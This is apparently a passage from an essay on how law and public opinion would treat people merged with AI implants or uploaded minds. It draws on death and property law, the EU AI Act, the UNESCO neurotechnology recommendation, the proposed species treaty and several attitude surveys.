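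If the scan had destroyed her brain, most US states would also treat her as dead, because her whole brain would have permanently stopped working. Her property would then pass to her heirs, even if the upload objected in court. The upload might still gain power indirectly, through a company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a company whose rules require it to follow a computer program's decisions, and then leave the program in charge.

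In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which covers devices that read or change activity in the nervous system. It calls for explicit consent and protection of mental privacy, warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity, and advises against non-medical use by children. It would apply to a merged person's implant and perhaps to the scan that produced an upload, but not to the upload itself, which has no nervous system.

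Annas, Andrews and Isasi proposed a much stricter agreement in 2002, a treaty to preserve the human species. They wanted to prevent the violence they predicted between posthumans and ordinary humans. The treaty would require countries to ban anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm carrying deliberate, inheritable genetic changes. But it is about reproduction, so it would allow every adult to merge with AI or upload. No country is bound by it, though around 30 European countries have accepted a similar ban on inheritable changes in the Oviedo Convention of 1997.

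| Rule | Merged person | Upload |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | May oversee AI | Probably may not, and might need an overseer |
| Idaho and Utah laws | A person, as before | Not a person, if a court calls her AI |
| UNESCO recommendation | Protected as a user | Not covered after the scan |
| Proposed species treaty | Not covered | Not covered |

These rules treat the merged woman as an ordinary citizen, regardless of the AI in her head. Regulators would also find it hard to allow merging as medicine but forbid it as enhancement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* explains that whether a technology is an enhancement depends on how somebody uses it. A company could win approval for an implant that treats memory loss, and some doctors might then offer it to healthy people.

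### What people think of implants and uploads

US public opinion is mostly against brain implants for healthy people. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 US adults about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information faster and more accurately. Widespread use would be bad for society according to 56%, and good according to 13%. Most (78%) would not want a chip themselves, but 77% favoured using them to help paralysed people move. Implants would be more acceptable to 59% if people could switch the effects on and off. This suggests that the public, like philosophers, cares about being able to refuse.

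Mika Koverola and colleagues found a similar line in 2022. In six experiments, people read short stories about patients with brain implants. They generally approved of implants that treated a problem, and even of ones that brought a patient up to the best human level, but objected more to ones that gave superhuman abilities.

People also dislike the idea of a duty to enhance. *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement* describes a survey of 80 British students about drugs for pilots, doctors and others with highly responsible jobs. Only one student thought such people might be morally obliged to take them, and 44% completely disagreed. The paper on neuroergonomics, however, cites a survey in which more than 90% of Swiss college students were willing to try new products that would raise their IQ. The surveys asked different people different questions, but both results are what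 one would expect from the lawyers with implants, since someone can want an advantage for herself without wanting anyone to have to take it.

Attitudes to uploading seem to depend partly on temperament. In four studies published in 2018, Michael Laakasuo and colleagues asked a total of about 950 people to judge a scientist who moved his mind into a computer. Science fiction fans were more likely to approve, while people who were easily disgusted by sexual matters or cared a lot about purity were more likely to condemn him. The participants judged what he did, so their answers don't show whether they thought the mind in the computer was human.

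Noah Castelo and colleagues came closer to that question in 2019, when they asked people about consumers who used products to improve their mental abilities. People saw the user as fully human when the products restored a lost ability, but as less human when the same products took someone beyond the normal level. That judgement would be mistaken by every criterion in the tally except perhaps the one about values, but an enhanced candidate for office would still have to win those people's votes.
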